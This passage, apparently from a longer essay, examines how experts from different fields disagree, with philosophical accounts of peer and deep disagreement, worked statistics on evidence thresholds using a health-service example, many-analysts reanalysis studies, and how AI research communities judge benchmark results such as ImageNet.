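Sometimes people have good reason to argue about a word. Two people can mean different things by a word and still disagree about how best to use it, and they often press their case simply by using it in their own way. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) call this a metalinguistic negotiation. They therefore reject the inference, often made by philosophers, that two people who genuinely disagree about whether an act is good must mean the same thing by "good".

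By saying that the woman "needs" home visits, the ethnographer may be recommending that the service count isolation as a need, and the engineer may be opposing this. To settle the disagreement, they have to compare what would happen under each definition, including who would gain or lose a place and whether staff could apply it consistently. They can't settle it with a dictionary or a survey of how most people use the word.

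Not everyone accepts this account. *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* (2023) argues that such negotiations are less common than Plunkett and Sundell assume, partly because the account implies that speakers don't know what they are saying. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that people can have a genuine dispute about values without negotiating over a word, and that negotiating over a word isn't enough to create such a dispute. The team's situation lends Marques some support. If the managers removed the word "need" from every document, the ethnographer and the engineer would still argue about whether to send a nurse to the woman. They care about the word because it affects who gets a place. It would therefore help to ask directly who should get a place, and then choose a definition that fits the answer.

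### Disagreements in which nobody is wrong

In a faultless disagreement, neither side is mistaken. If one person finds haggis tasty and another doesn't, it seems odd to say that either has made an error. Cohnitz and Marques explain why this is hard to account for. If "tasty" just means "tasty to me", both people are right, but they no longer disagree. In the same way, someone who says that Sara is short for a volleyball player doesn't disagree with someone who says that she isn't short for a Brazilian. The philosopher Torfinn Huvenes suggests that people can disagree in their preferences rather than their beliefs, so nobody has to believe anything false.

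The argument about home visits could be like this if the engineer and the ethnographer agreed on the facts and differed only over whether to favour the woman or the man with heart failure. If there is no truth about which preference is better, neither is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether there are such truths, and designers who choose an AI system's values face the same question.

The team shouldn't call a disagreement faultless just because it concerns values. The engineer may favour the man partly because of a belief that isolated patients usually turn nurses away, and that belief could be false. If the two agree on the facts and still disagree about whom to favour, they need a fair way to choose.

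### When an equal disagrees

Suppose the team agrees that "the woman needs home visits" means she will be admitted to hospital within a year without them. After reading the same file, the psychologist thinks she will be admitted and the economist thinks she won't. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have equal evidence and equal ability to judge it. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each friend should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

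This is the conciliatory position. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Equal evidence: the psychologist and the economist have read the same file, so neither can blame the other's answer on missing information.
2. Equal reliability: they have been right equally often on questions like this one, so when they differ, each is as likely as the other to have made the mistake.
3. Independent assessment: a reason to discount the other person's answer must come from outside the disputed reasoning. The psychologist may point out that the economist was up all night, but may not argue that the economist must have slipped because the answer is obviously yes.

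If all three hold, neither has reason to favour their own answer, and both should become less confident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes the strongest version, the Equal Weight View, under which a person who is 70% confident and a peer who is 30% confident should both move to 50%. They average their confidence, not their answers, so the friends have no reason to think that everyone owes $44, and the team has no reason to send the nurse half as often.

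The effect of a disagreement is easy to calculate for a yes/no question. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, that the first judge is right with probability *p* and the second with probability *q* whichever answer is true, and that their errors are independent. If the first says yes and the second says no, then

P(yes) = *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*].

If two judges are each right 80% of the time, then in 100 cases the first will be right and the second wrong in about 16, and the reverse will happen in another 16, so when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. If the second judge is right only 60% of the time, the first is right alone in 32 cases and the second in 12, so the first is right in 32 of their 44 disagreements, or about 73%. This fits the general idea of conciliation in *Conciliation and Peer-Demotion in the Epistemology of Disagreement*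 (2012), which is to move towards another person's opinion in proportion to how much one trusts it.

When two judges are equally accurate, a disagreement leaves the odds even. This holds even if they tend to make mistakes on the same patients, because each is still right alone equally often. When the 80% and 60% judges disagree, the first judge's chance of being right depends on how their mistakes overlap. It could be anywhere from 67%, if they are never both wrong, to 100%, if the weaker judge is never right when the stronger is wrong. The share of similar patients who are admitted can matter more than this overlap. If only one in ten patients like the woman goes into hospital, and the 80% judge says yes while an independent 60% judge says no, her chance of admission is about 23%, so no is still the more likely answer.

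Thomas Kelly gave an influential reply in 2005. Suppose the psychologist has read the file correctly and it supports yes. After the conversation, the psychologist has the file and two opposing opinions. The opinions cancel out, leaving the file, which still supports yes. Kelly also argued that an opinion formed by reading the file isn't further evidence about the woman, so treating it as evidence counts the file twice. On this steadfast position, a person who judged the evidence correctly may stay as confident as before.

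Kelly's critics answered that a competent person's reading of the evidence does add something to it, just as a forensic expert's opinion adds to the physical evidence in a trial. Kelly later accepted that a peer's opinion deserves some weight but insisted that the original evidence counts too. He imagined two people whose evidence supports only 30% confidence in a hypothesis. Both misread it, and one is 70% confident while the other is 90% confident. If they split the difference, both end up at 80%, and Kelly found it implausible that comparing two mistakes could make that confidence reasonable.

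The steadfast advice is a problem because someone who misread the file will feel just as entitled to follow it. But Kelly's example does show that the calculation leaves out the contents of the file and uses only the judges' past records. Those records may be all that a manager who can't interpret the file has to go on. The psychologist and the economist can reread the file and look for the point where their readings diverge, and they should usually do that before they average anything.

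### Judges from different fields

The engineer and the ethnographer are much further from being peers, partly because they have different evidence. The engineer has years of medical records, and the ethnographer has spent two afternoons in the woman's kitchen. In *The value of epistemic disagreement in scientific practice*, De Cruz and De Smedt (2013) separate evidence in a narrow sense, such as published findings that everyone can consult, from evidence in a broad sense, which includes a person's training and background knowledge. They think scientists who share the narrow kind can be peers. Their example is two groups of chimpanzee researchers, one in Kyoto and one at a Max Planck institute in Germany. Each can read the other's results, but they disagree about how to house the animals and how close an experimenter should get to them.

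The engineer and the ethnographer could likewise swap records and interview notes, but neither could hand over the experience needed to interpret them. Some philosophers think that private evidence of this sort entitles a person to stand firm. Richard Feldman replies that the other person has private evidence too. The ethnographer needs some reason, beyond having been there, to think that the kitchen conversations are more informative than the engineer's experience with records.

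Their reliability is no easier to compare. The engineer has a record of accurate predictions, and the ethnographer has a record of accounts that make sense of people's lives. They could each predict admissions for 50 patients and check the results after a year. This would be a useful test, but it would favour the engineer, whose method is designed to predict recorded outcomes. The engineer also can't dismiss the ethnographer by saying that interviews aren't proper evidence, because whether they are is part of the disagreement.

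So they will rarely be able to establish that they are peers, but that doesn't entitle them to ignore each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the situation to guessing which of two people is heavier. The two hardly ever weigh exactly the same, but an observer who can't tell the difference has no reason to bet on either. Similarly, a person who can't tell who is better placed to judge has no reason to prefer their own view. The formula gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose the engineer is right 80% of the time and thinks the ethnographer is equally likely to be right 60% or 90% of the time. With even starting odds and independent errors, the engineer's confidence should fall from 80% to about 57% when they disagree.

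People with different evidence do better to exchange it than to meet in the middle automatically. The ethnographer may have learned, for example, that the woman stopped collecting her heart tablets in March, which the engineer can check. Agreement also counts for more when it rests on different evidence. If two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time both say yes, the chance that they are right rises to about 94%, whereas averaging their confidence would leave it at 80%.

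### When there is no shared way to settle it

Arguments normally rely on a lot of agreement. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, Fogelin (1985) describes two people planning their errands. One wants to buy the fish last, and the other wants to go to the supermarket last so the ice cream won't melt. They can argue about this because both know the roads and neither wants melted ice cream. People also share ways of settling disputes. Baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look it up, and if one of them won't accept the record book, there is little point in continuing.

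In a deep disagreement, people also differ on the principles or methods that could settle the matter. Fogelin's examples are abortion and racial quotas. Two people may agree on all the history and statistics behind a quota and still disagree about it, because one thinks only individuals can have moral claims and the other thinks groups can have them too. Both may be unbiased and consistent. Fogelin concluded that some disagreements are "not subject to rational resolution", though he didn't claim they are common.

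The dispute about home visits would be deep if the engineer held that only a measured outcome can show need, and the ethnographer held that no measurement can show it without the patient's own account. Neither more records nor more interviews would then settle it. But they would probably still agree about a lot. If a nurse visited and found the woman short of breath with an empty tablet box, both would count that as evidence. Calling their disagreement deep gives them an excuse to stop arguing, so they would do well to look for such cases first.

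Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, finds two readings of Fogelin's pessimism. The first is that framework principles are by their nature beyond rational argument, and the second is that argument can fail because the people involved lack common ground. Feldman replied to the first reading, and he and others hold that there can be good reasons for or against a basic principle even if one side doesn't recognise them. This may be true, but it won't help two colleagues who need to agree soon. The second reading is more useful to them, because people who work together can acquire common ground. Borge and Lo Guercio, in *Learning from Scientific Disagreement*, examine a dispute about how much randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, can prove in medicine. They conclude that scientists may stand firm in some disagreements.

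### The small skeletons of Flores

De Cruz and De Smedt go further and argue that standing firm in a disagreement can improve research. Their example is the dispute over the bones of very small people, which excavators found in 2003 in a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores. The most complete skeleton belonged to an adult about 1.06 metres tall, with a brain only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. The discoverers announced a new species, *Homo floresiensis*, whose ancestors had shrunk over many generations on the island, as elephants and hippos have on other islands. Other researchers thought the bones came from modern humans with a growth disorder.

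Most supporters of the new species came from palaeontology and archaeology, and most supporters of the disorder had a clinical or genetic background, with exceptions on both sides. They often interpreted the same feature in opposite ways. The skull was lopsided, for instance, which one side put down to the weight of the soil on soft bone and the other to disease. De Cruz and De Smedt consider this a deep disagreement between peers, and they think the researchers gained from it in three ways:

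- They looked for new evidence that might convince their opponents. When critics said that a thyroid disorder could produce the primitive-looking wrist, defenders of the new species compared the bones with those of people who had the disorder. They reported that the skeleton's braincase was too small and its feet too long for this explanation.
- They re-examined old assumptions. Critics had argued that the brain was too small for a dwarfed species, because a mammal's brain usually shrinks less than its body. Later work on extinct dwarf hippos showed that the relationship was more complicated.
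- They caught each other's oversights. Supporters of the new species had not considered that illness might affect the wrist, and their critics had overlooked how much the brains of people with abnormally small heads vary in shape.

These are real gains, but De Cruz and De Smedt can't show how much of the work would have happened without the disagreement, since such a spectacular find was bound to attract close study. The two sides also didn't always share their evidence. Zimmer (2005), in *The Hobbit War*, reports that Teuku Jacob, a leading sceptic, took possession of the bones and locked them away from the researchers who had found them. Disagreement is unlikely to improve research if one side can't examine the material.

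A researcher also doesn't have to be confident in a hypothesis to work on it. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the new species is real has good reason to compare more wrists. De Cruz and De Smedt believe that people who suspend judgement get much less of the benefit. They may be right about motivation, but one case isn't enough to establish it. Šešelja (2026), in *Scientific Disagreements*, separates how a disagreement affects scientists' attitudes to their own theory from how it affects their attitudes to their opponents' theory. Scientists can keep their own theory and still take the rival more seriously, which is close to what De Cruz and De Smedt recommend.

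The dispute was still open when they wrote. They said that much older fossils showing how the species had evolved would settle it. In 2016 researchers announced teeth and part of a jaw, about 700,000 years old, from similarly small people on Flores. Excavators had been working at the site since before the dispute began, so the dispute wasn't the only reason the fossils were found. By 2017 the philosopher Adrian Currie, in *Why disagree?*, treated *Homo floresiensis* as a species and described a debate about which lineage it came from.

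The palaeontologists could also wait, and a health service often can't. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, people can suspend judgement about what to believe, but until a doctor decides whether to operate, the patient goes without the operation. While the team argues about the woman, she gets no visits, which is the outcome the engineer argued for. The team could instead send a nurse for three months and record what happens. This would settle her case for now and give both of them some evidence they don't have.

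## When standards of evidence conflict

More evidence will help the health service team only if its members can agree on what the evidence shows. A pessimist could argue that people from different fields have no sound way to do this:

1. Fields hold different standards of evidence.
2. No neutral standard ranks these standards.
3. A joint design needs one verdict on whether it works.
4. So the verdict is arbitrary, or the stronger party imposes it.

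Each premise has some support. The physicists and biologists Knorr Cetina studied did work to different standards, and the service does have to produce a single list of 500 patients. But the argument is much weaker when fields differ in how much evidence they require than when they require different kinds.

### One result under several standards

Suppose the service tests the nurse's weekly phone calls before anyone builds a model. It recruits 626 patients, picks half of them at random to get the calls, and after six months gives everyone the psychologist's questionnaire about how well they are coping. The 313 patients who got the calls score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average than the 313 who didn't. (The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small.)

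The psychologist asks how often chance would produce a gap this large if the calls did nothing. With *n* patients in each group and a difference of *d* standard deviations, the test statistic is

*z* = *d* × √(*n*/2) = 0.2 × √(313/2) ≈ 2.5.

By chance alone, *z* would be at least this far from zero about 1.2% of the time, so *p* ≈ 0.012. Psychologists usually accept a result if *p* is below 0.05, so this one passes.

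A particle physicist wouldn't call it a discovery. The convention in that field is five sigma, a *z* of at least 5, which would occur by chance in the expected direction about once in 3.5 million attempts. If the measured difference stayed at 0.2, the trial would need about 1,250 patients in each group to reach that threshold. But the measured difference varies from trial to trial, so even if the true difference is 0.2, half of all trials that size would fall short. The service would need about 1,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of passing.

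The engineer wants to know how well a patient's score reveals whether they got the calls. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the best rule is to guess "calls" for everyone above the midpoint between the two averages. This rule is right Φ(*d*/2) = Φ(0.1) ≈ 54% of the time, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Whether a patient got the calls accounts for only about 1% of the variation in scores. Someone who judges findings by what they predict may see little use in this one.

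The economist might be more impressed, because a difference too small to reveal much about one patient can still matter a lot to a whole population. Suppose patients need urgent help if they score more than two standard deviations below the average for people without calls. About 2.3% of patients without calls score that low. If the calls raised everyone's score by 0.2 standard deviations, the figure would fall to about 1.4%. Among all 40,000 patients, that would be a drop from roughly 910 people to 560. However, the trial doesn't show that the calls help everyone equally, and these figures don't settle whether it is worth paying a nurse to phone 40,000 people.

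Nobody has made an arithmetical mistake. All of these figures come from the same difference of 0.2.

### How sure is sure enough

The psychologist and the physicist want the same kind of evidence and differ only in how much they require. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) explains why the data alone can't set such a threshold. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should want much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

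Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, a term from Carl Hempel. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) applies the idea to animal studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. In any given experiment, a stricter significance level gives fewer false positives, in which researchers blame the chemical for cancers it didn't cause, but more false negatives, in which they miss a real danger. The phone call trial has the same problem. If the calls raise scores by 0.2, a trial of this size will detect the effect about 70% of the time under the 0.05 rule and less than 1% under the five-sigma rule. To reduce both kinds of error, the service would need a bigger or more accurate trial.

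Decision theory gives a simple rule for setting a threshold. Let *P* be the probability that a patient's heart failure is getting worse. If a nurse visits and the patient is fine, the service pays the cost of a false alarm, and if nobody visits and the patient is getting worse, it pays the cost of a miss. A visit has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × cost of false alarm, and staying away has an expected cost of *P* × cost of miss. The visit is the better choice if

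*P* > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss).

If a wasted visit costs £100, and a missed deterioration costs £1,900 in harm and hospital care that a visit would have prevented, the threshold for a visit is 100/2,000, or 5%. Suppose the model gives a man a 12% chance of getting worse. The ethnographer wants a nurse to see him. The engineer has set the software to flag only patients above 50%, a common default, and sees no reason for a visit. But a 50% threshold makes sense only if a wasted visit is as bad as a missed deterioration, and the engineer doesn't believe that. Once they write the costs down, they agree that a nurse should visit.

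They don't even need to agree exactly on the costs. If the economist puts the cost of a miss at £900 and the ethnographer puts it at £4,900, their thresholds are 10% and 2%, and the man is above both. They would have to resolve their disagreement only for a patient between the two thresholds, such as one at 6%.

The rule requires the probability that a hypothesis is true, which a *p*-value doesn't give. Rudner describes the 5% level as a risk of being wrong one time in twenty, but this holds only when the hypothesis is false. Imagine 1,000 trials like this one, each testing a different way to help patients cope, where 100 of the methods work and raise scores by 0.2. About 70 of those will pass the 0.05 threshold, and so will about 45 of the 900 that do nothing, so 39% of the successes will be mistakes. Particle physicists search enormous amounts of data for things that mostly aren't there,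 which is a good reason for them to be stricter than psychologists. A physicist who joined the health service would have less reason to be so strict, and could adopt a less strict threshold without giving up any principle.

Some thresholds are less well supported. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's statement that there is "nothing sacred" about the three levels then in common use, and that they became established without rigid theoretical justification. A team shouldn't have much trouble giving up such a threshold.

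One objection to Rudner is that scientists should report the probability and leave the decision to others. The philosopher Ernan McMullin held that the consequences of acting on a theory are irrelevant to theoretical science proper, and that the people who apply the theory should weigh them. Rudner had already answered a similar objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 12% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 12%, so the same problem comes back. This reply doesn't prove much, since a scientist could report the 12% as uncertain too. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), Steele grants that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions.

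Douglas has a more practical answer. Scientists take inductive risks long before they report anything, when they choose a method or decide how to classify an unclear observation, and the people who use the result never see those choices. The engineer, for example, has to decide how to handle gaps in patients' records. Treating a missing test as a normal one will make some sick people look healthy. When the managers see "12%", they can't correct for that choice unless the engineer mentions it.

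### When more data would not help

A bigger trial could satisfy the psychologist and the physicist, but not the engineer. With a million patients in each group, *z* would be above 140, but a guess about who got the calls would still be right only 54% of the time. If more of the same evidence would eventually satisfy everyone, they differ over a threshold. If it wouldn't, they probably want different kinds of evidence.

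The engineer and the psychologist are on opposite sides of an old divide in statistics, which Leo Breiman described in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). In what he called the data modelling culture, researchers model how the data came about in order to understand the process. In the algorithmic modelling culture, they treat the process as unknown and judge a method by how accurately it predicts.

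A variable can predict an outcome well without explaining it. Having a grab rail in the bathroom might be one of the best predictors of a fall, because people tend to have rails fitted once they are unsteady on their feet. The engineer would be right to include rails in a model that forecasts falls, but anyone who concluded that rails cause falls and had them removed would hurt people. The phone calls do have an effect, as far as the trial can show, but they are almost no help in predicting what will happen to a particular patient.

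The two standards often apply to different questions, and a service may need to answer both. It can use prediction to find the people who are likely to fall and explanation to decide what to do for them. The conflict is harder to avoid when the service wants one score for how much each patient would benefit from extra care. Such a score estimates a causal effect for an individual, and nobody can check it directly against the records, because no patient both gets the care and goes without it.

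Some evidence suggests that prediction is becoming a more important standard in science. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of scientific publications from 1990 to 2025 for the names of 255 machine-learning techniques and found 4.9 million publications that mentioned at least one. They classed techniques whose workings a reader can inspect, such as linear and logistic regression, as tools for inference, or understanding, and neural networks as tools for prediction. Since about 2015, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, has grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole in every broad domain, while the two kinds of regression have mostly grown at the same rate as the literature or more slowly. Méndez Isla and colleagues conclude that predictive performance is becoming a dominant standard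 even in fields that used to insist on interpretable models.

The counts don't quite establish this, because a technique isn't a standard of evidence. Doctors have long used logistic regression to predict who will fall ill, and a researcher can use a neural network as one step in estimating a causal effect. The social science results are also mixed. Méndez Isla and colleagues found that regression's share stayed roughly the same or rose slightly between the years before and after 2015, but their yearly figures show a pronounced decline. Still, if researchers are changing their methods this much, a field's present standard may be less permanent than the pessimist assumes.

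Interviews and experiments have less in common. The trial can estimate the average effect of the calls, which twenty interviews can't do with any precision. The interviews might reveal something the questionnaire doesn't cover, for example that some patients dread the calls because they think the nurse is checking whether they still deserve their benefits. Many ethnographers decide they have enough evidence when new interviews stop turning up anything new, but this isn't a stricter or looser version of the 0.05 rule.

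However, it is possible to say roughly what each method is good for. If one patient in ten dreads the calls and would say so, twenty interviews with randomly chosen patients have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one of them. A small number of interviews can therefore reveal that a problem exists, but gives a poor estimate of how common it is. If an interview reveals dread, the team can add a question about it to the next questionnaire to measure this. But studying more patients won't settle whether the ethnographer is right that a tick in a box doesn't capture what the patient meant.

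### The same data, different answers

The pessimist's first premise is that standards of evidence belong to fields. If differences between fields were the main source of conflict, researchers with similar training should mostly agree when they test the same hypothesis on the same data. Several large projects have tested whether they do.

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams data on 2,053 professional footballers and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The team leaders came from psychology, statistics, economics, sociology and other fields. The teams' odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, almost three times the odds, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect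 and nine didn't. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and the ratings they gave one another's work each explained little of the spread.

Part of the spread came from the imprecise question. Some teams asked whether dark-skinned players got more red cards. Others asked whether referees treated otherwise similar players differently, which requires adjusting for factors such as position. Still others looked for whatever best predicted a red card, so the project mixed prediction with explanation. The answers vary much less when the question is limited to unequal treatment. Across 486 plausible versions of that analysis, the odds ratios have a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the original teams. These estimates could still all be wrong, because the data lack important information, such as how many minutes each player spent on the pitch.

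*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger project with 73 teams, most with a background in sociology or political science. The teams used international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Of their 1,253 estimates, about a quarter were negative and statistically significant, about 17% were positive and significant, and the rest were not significant. The teams drew 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data couldn't test it.

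Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 common decisions that the teams had made, such as which countries to include, but these and the researchers' characteristics left more than 95% of the variation in the estimates unexplained. Even this long list of decisions was a poor guide to what an analysis would find, though the results weren't random, because each followed from the team's data and code. The teams, though from the same field, also didn't share a standard for interpreting their estimates. They had to decide for themselves what counted as support, and the share of a team's results that backed its conclusion accounted for only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

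Researchers still disagree about what caused these differences. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same data and found that teams in favour of immigration tended to report more positive effects than teams against it, largely because they had designed their analyses differently. The gap between their average estimates was small until Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' disciplines and a few other characteristics. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reply that the finding depends on a coding error that in effect left out 80 data points from four teams that contradicted it. With the error corrected, the effect is no longer statistically significant, so the claim about ideology looks weak for now.

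Both of the original projects used questions on which researchers might have been unusually likely to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) took 100 published studies from a stratified random sample and had at least five people reanalyse one claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. All the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims.

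They agreed less about the size of the effects. Only about a third of the new estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% were within 0.2. The wider margin is so generous that, for a result like the phone call trial's, an estimate of zero would count as a match.

Differences between economics, political science and psychology were small in this sample. Study design mattered more. Results and conclusions from experiments held up under reanalysis 15 to 20 percentage points more often than those from observational data. These comparisons were exploratory, and the reanalysts had seen the original papers, which may have biased their choices towards the published ones. Still, a team worried about disagreement would probably gain more from running a randomised trial than from hiring people from a single discipline.

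Handing the analysis to AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts built from different language models and given differently worded instructions tested the same hypotheses on three datasets, and separate runs often reached opposite conclusions. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) covers ten papers, and every analysis that overturned a paper's conclusion had been rated valid by an independent check. AI does greatly reduce the work needed to see how much results vary. A project with 164 teams of human analysts took about 27 person-years.

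These studies don't refute the first premise, because everyone in them was doing statistics on numerical data, and the study of referee bias included no ethnographers. But they make differences between fields look less distinctive as a source of disagreement. Four economists could easily have disagreed about the phone calls too, and few people would conclude from that that economists can't work together.

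### Criticism across fields

Even if the second premise is right and no neutral standard ranks all the others, people can still criticise one another's work productively. The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), set out four conditions under which criticism makes a community's knowledge more objective. The community needs recognised places for criticism, such as journals and meetings. Its beliefs must change over time in response to that criticism. Critics need some shared standards to appeal to. Finally, qualified people must have equal intellectual authority, so that no view wins merely because its supporters are powerful. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), Longino called this last condition "tempered" equality, which allows for differences in expertise.

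The immigration project gives some idea of why shared standards matter. After the teams had seen one another's results, any of them could have changed its preferred analysis and resubmitted, but none did. Some results and conclusions did change after the organisers told teams that they couldn't reproduce their numbers, because of coding mistakes or because the code didn't match the model the team had meant to run. Everybody accepted such errors as a reason to think a result was wrong, whereas a different answer from another team gave no particular reason to think so. Auspurg and Brüderl's complaint about the 80 data points is also of this kind, and someone who has never studied immigration can check it.

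The engineer and the ethnographer share fewer standards than two sociologists would, but they share some. Both think it is wrong to leave out cases because they don't fit, and both expect a colleague to be able to show where a claim came from. The ethnographer can ask the engineer which patients the database lacks, and the engineer can ask how the ethnographer chose whom to interview and whether anyone said they liked the calls. Either might have to change a conclusion as a result, even if they never agree on whether numbers or interviews are better in general.

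They also don't need to rank their standards in general, because the team has a particular decision to make and some standards suit it badly. It would be silly to wait for five sigma before making a low-stakes phone call, or to approve a risky drug based on a few enthusiastic interviews. This answer works as long as people agree on what the decision is for. If the engineer wants to prevent hospital admissions and the ethnographer wants patients to feel less abandoned, they will rank the evidence differently. Longino's conditions don't settle which aim should win or when to stop arguing, and the team has to deliver the service by a deadline.

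### One decision and who makes it

A joint design needs only one decision, which is less than the single verdict in the third premise. The psychologist could support the phone calls because *p* is 0.012, and the economist because they cost little for what they achieve. A sceptic who thinks there is only a 40% chance that the calls help anyone might also support them, if paying for useless calls would be a smaller loss than withholding useful ones. They can all support the calls while disagreeing about what the trial showed. Their standards are an obstacle only when they favour different designs, for example if one model has the lowest prediction error and another's selections are easier for patients to understand. The premise is right in that case, because the service can't use both lists.

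Even so, the choice doesn't have to be arbitrary. The team can try every analysis its members are willing to defend, as the CERN physicists did with their structure functions, and see whether the decision changes. If the calls look worthwhile in all of them, it doesn't matter which one the team prefers. The team shouldn't treat the analyses as votes or as independent evidence, though. Estimates from one dataset depend on one another, as *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) points out, so running twenty analyses on the same 626 patients doesn't enlarge the sample.

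If the analyses point to different decisions, the team can go back to how bad each mistake would be. Sometimes its members will disagree about that too, and somebody will have to decide. The pessimist has a point about power here. The managers could announce how they weighed the mistakes and why, and patients could object. If nobody raises the subject, whoever configures the software makes the decision. Rudner warned that scientists who ignore their value judgements still make them, only "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". The engineer set the 50% threshold that way, without meaning to overrule anybody. If the model rarely gave anyone more than a 50% chance, the threshold would have kept the nurse away from nearly everyone whose heart failure was getting worse.

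## How AI research communities decide what counts as a result

The engineer on the health service team judges a model by its error on records left out of its training. A specialist in AI safety might instead want to know what the model does when somebody tries to trick it, and a specialist in AI ethics might check whether it makes more mistakes about poor patients than about rich ones. Machine learning, AI safety and AI ethics share some members and methods, but each has its own meeting places and its own idea of a publishable result.

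### From a score to an ability

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the annual contest on ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs name what a photograph shows. It beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points. Reported error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers concluded that computers had become much better at classifying images in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the reasoning behind that conclusion into three steps, each with its own assumptions.

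The first step generalizes from the test photographs to further photographs of the same kind, and it rests on the same assumptions as the engineer's test on patients set aside. ImageNet has roughly 100 test photographs for each of its 1,000 categories, so chance alone would rarely move an error rate of 3.57% by more than about 0.1 percentage points. It is less clear that researchers built their models without help from those photographs. For years they tried out ideas on the same photographs and kept the ideas that scored well, which can inflate the best score. For example, if 100 teams submit models that are each right 80% of the time, and the models' mistakes are unrelated, the best score on a test of 1,000 photographs will typically be about 83%, purely by luck.

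In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet models on a new set of photographs, collected by following ImageNet's method. The models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new set but ranked in the same order. The newest models lost less than the older ones. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old photographs, the newest models should have lost at least as much, because their designers had had the longest to learn from past scores. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to small differences in how the two sets were collected.

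The second step is from ImageNet to other image benchmarks. It requires performance to hold up when the photographs, the categories or the scoring rule change. Rankings mostly hold up. When other researchers tested 16 ImageNet models on different image tasks, the order stayed almost the same. But scores can drop sharply after quite small changes to the pictures.

The third step is from benchmarks to image classification in general. More data can't help much here, because someone has to argue that the task, the categories and the scoring rule capture what people mean by classifying images. ImageNet's organisers added 90 breeds of dog to make the contest harder, so it tests more knowledge of dogs than most users would need. Each photograph has one official label, although about a fifth have several plausible ones. To allow for this, the contest lets a program make five guesses and gives it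 full marks if one is the official label. A program that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" therefore scores perfectly on a photograph labelled as a miniature schnauzer. Another that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets nothing, though all five could describe a photograph of a dog in a street.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how often a model will be wrong outside the benchmark. For example, researchers could fairly say that AlexNet's successors had improved on it, but they couldn't infer that those models would misclassify 3.57% of the photographs on someone's phone.

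Researchers often use benchmarks to credit large language models with general abilities such as legal reasoning. To infer an ability from a score, they need a theory of what the ability is and how it shows up in measurable behaviour. When a law student passes an exam, examiners can infer other legal skills because they have long experience of how these skills go together in people. They can't assume that the same skills go together in a language model.

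Researchers can also conclude too much from a low score. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 submissions tried to predict how American teenagers' lives were going, using surveys of about 4,200 families over 15 years. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.19 for school grades and 0.23 for material hardship. These scores would show that such outcomes are unpredictable only if the submissions had covered enough kinds of model, with enough data, and the surveys had recorded what mattered. The dataset had only a third as many families as variables. Researchers later turned from the engineer's kind of evidence to the ethnographer's and interviewed 40 of the teenagers and their families, concentrating on those whose grades the models had got wrong. The interviews revealed one reason for the poor predictions. One girl had done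 better than predicted thanks to strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey hadn't covered.

### How machine learning came to rely on benchmarks

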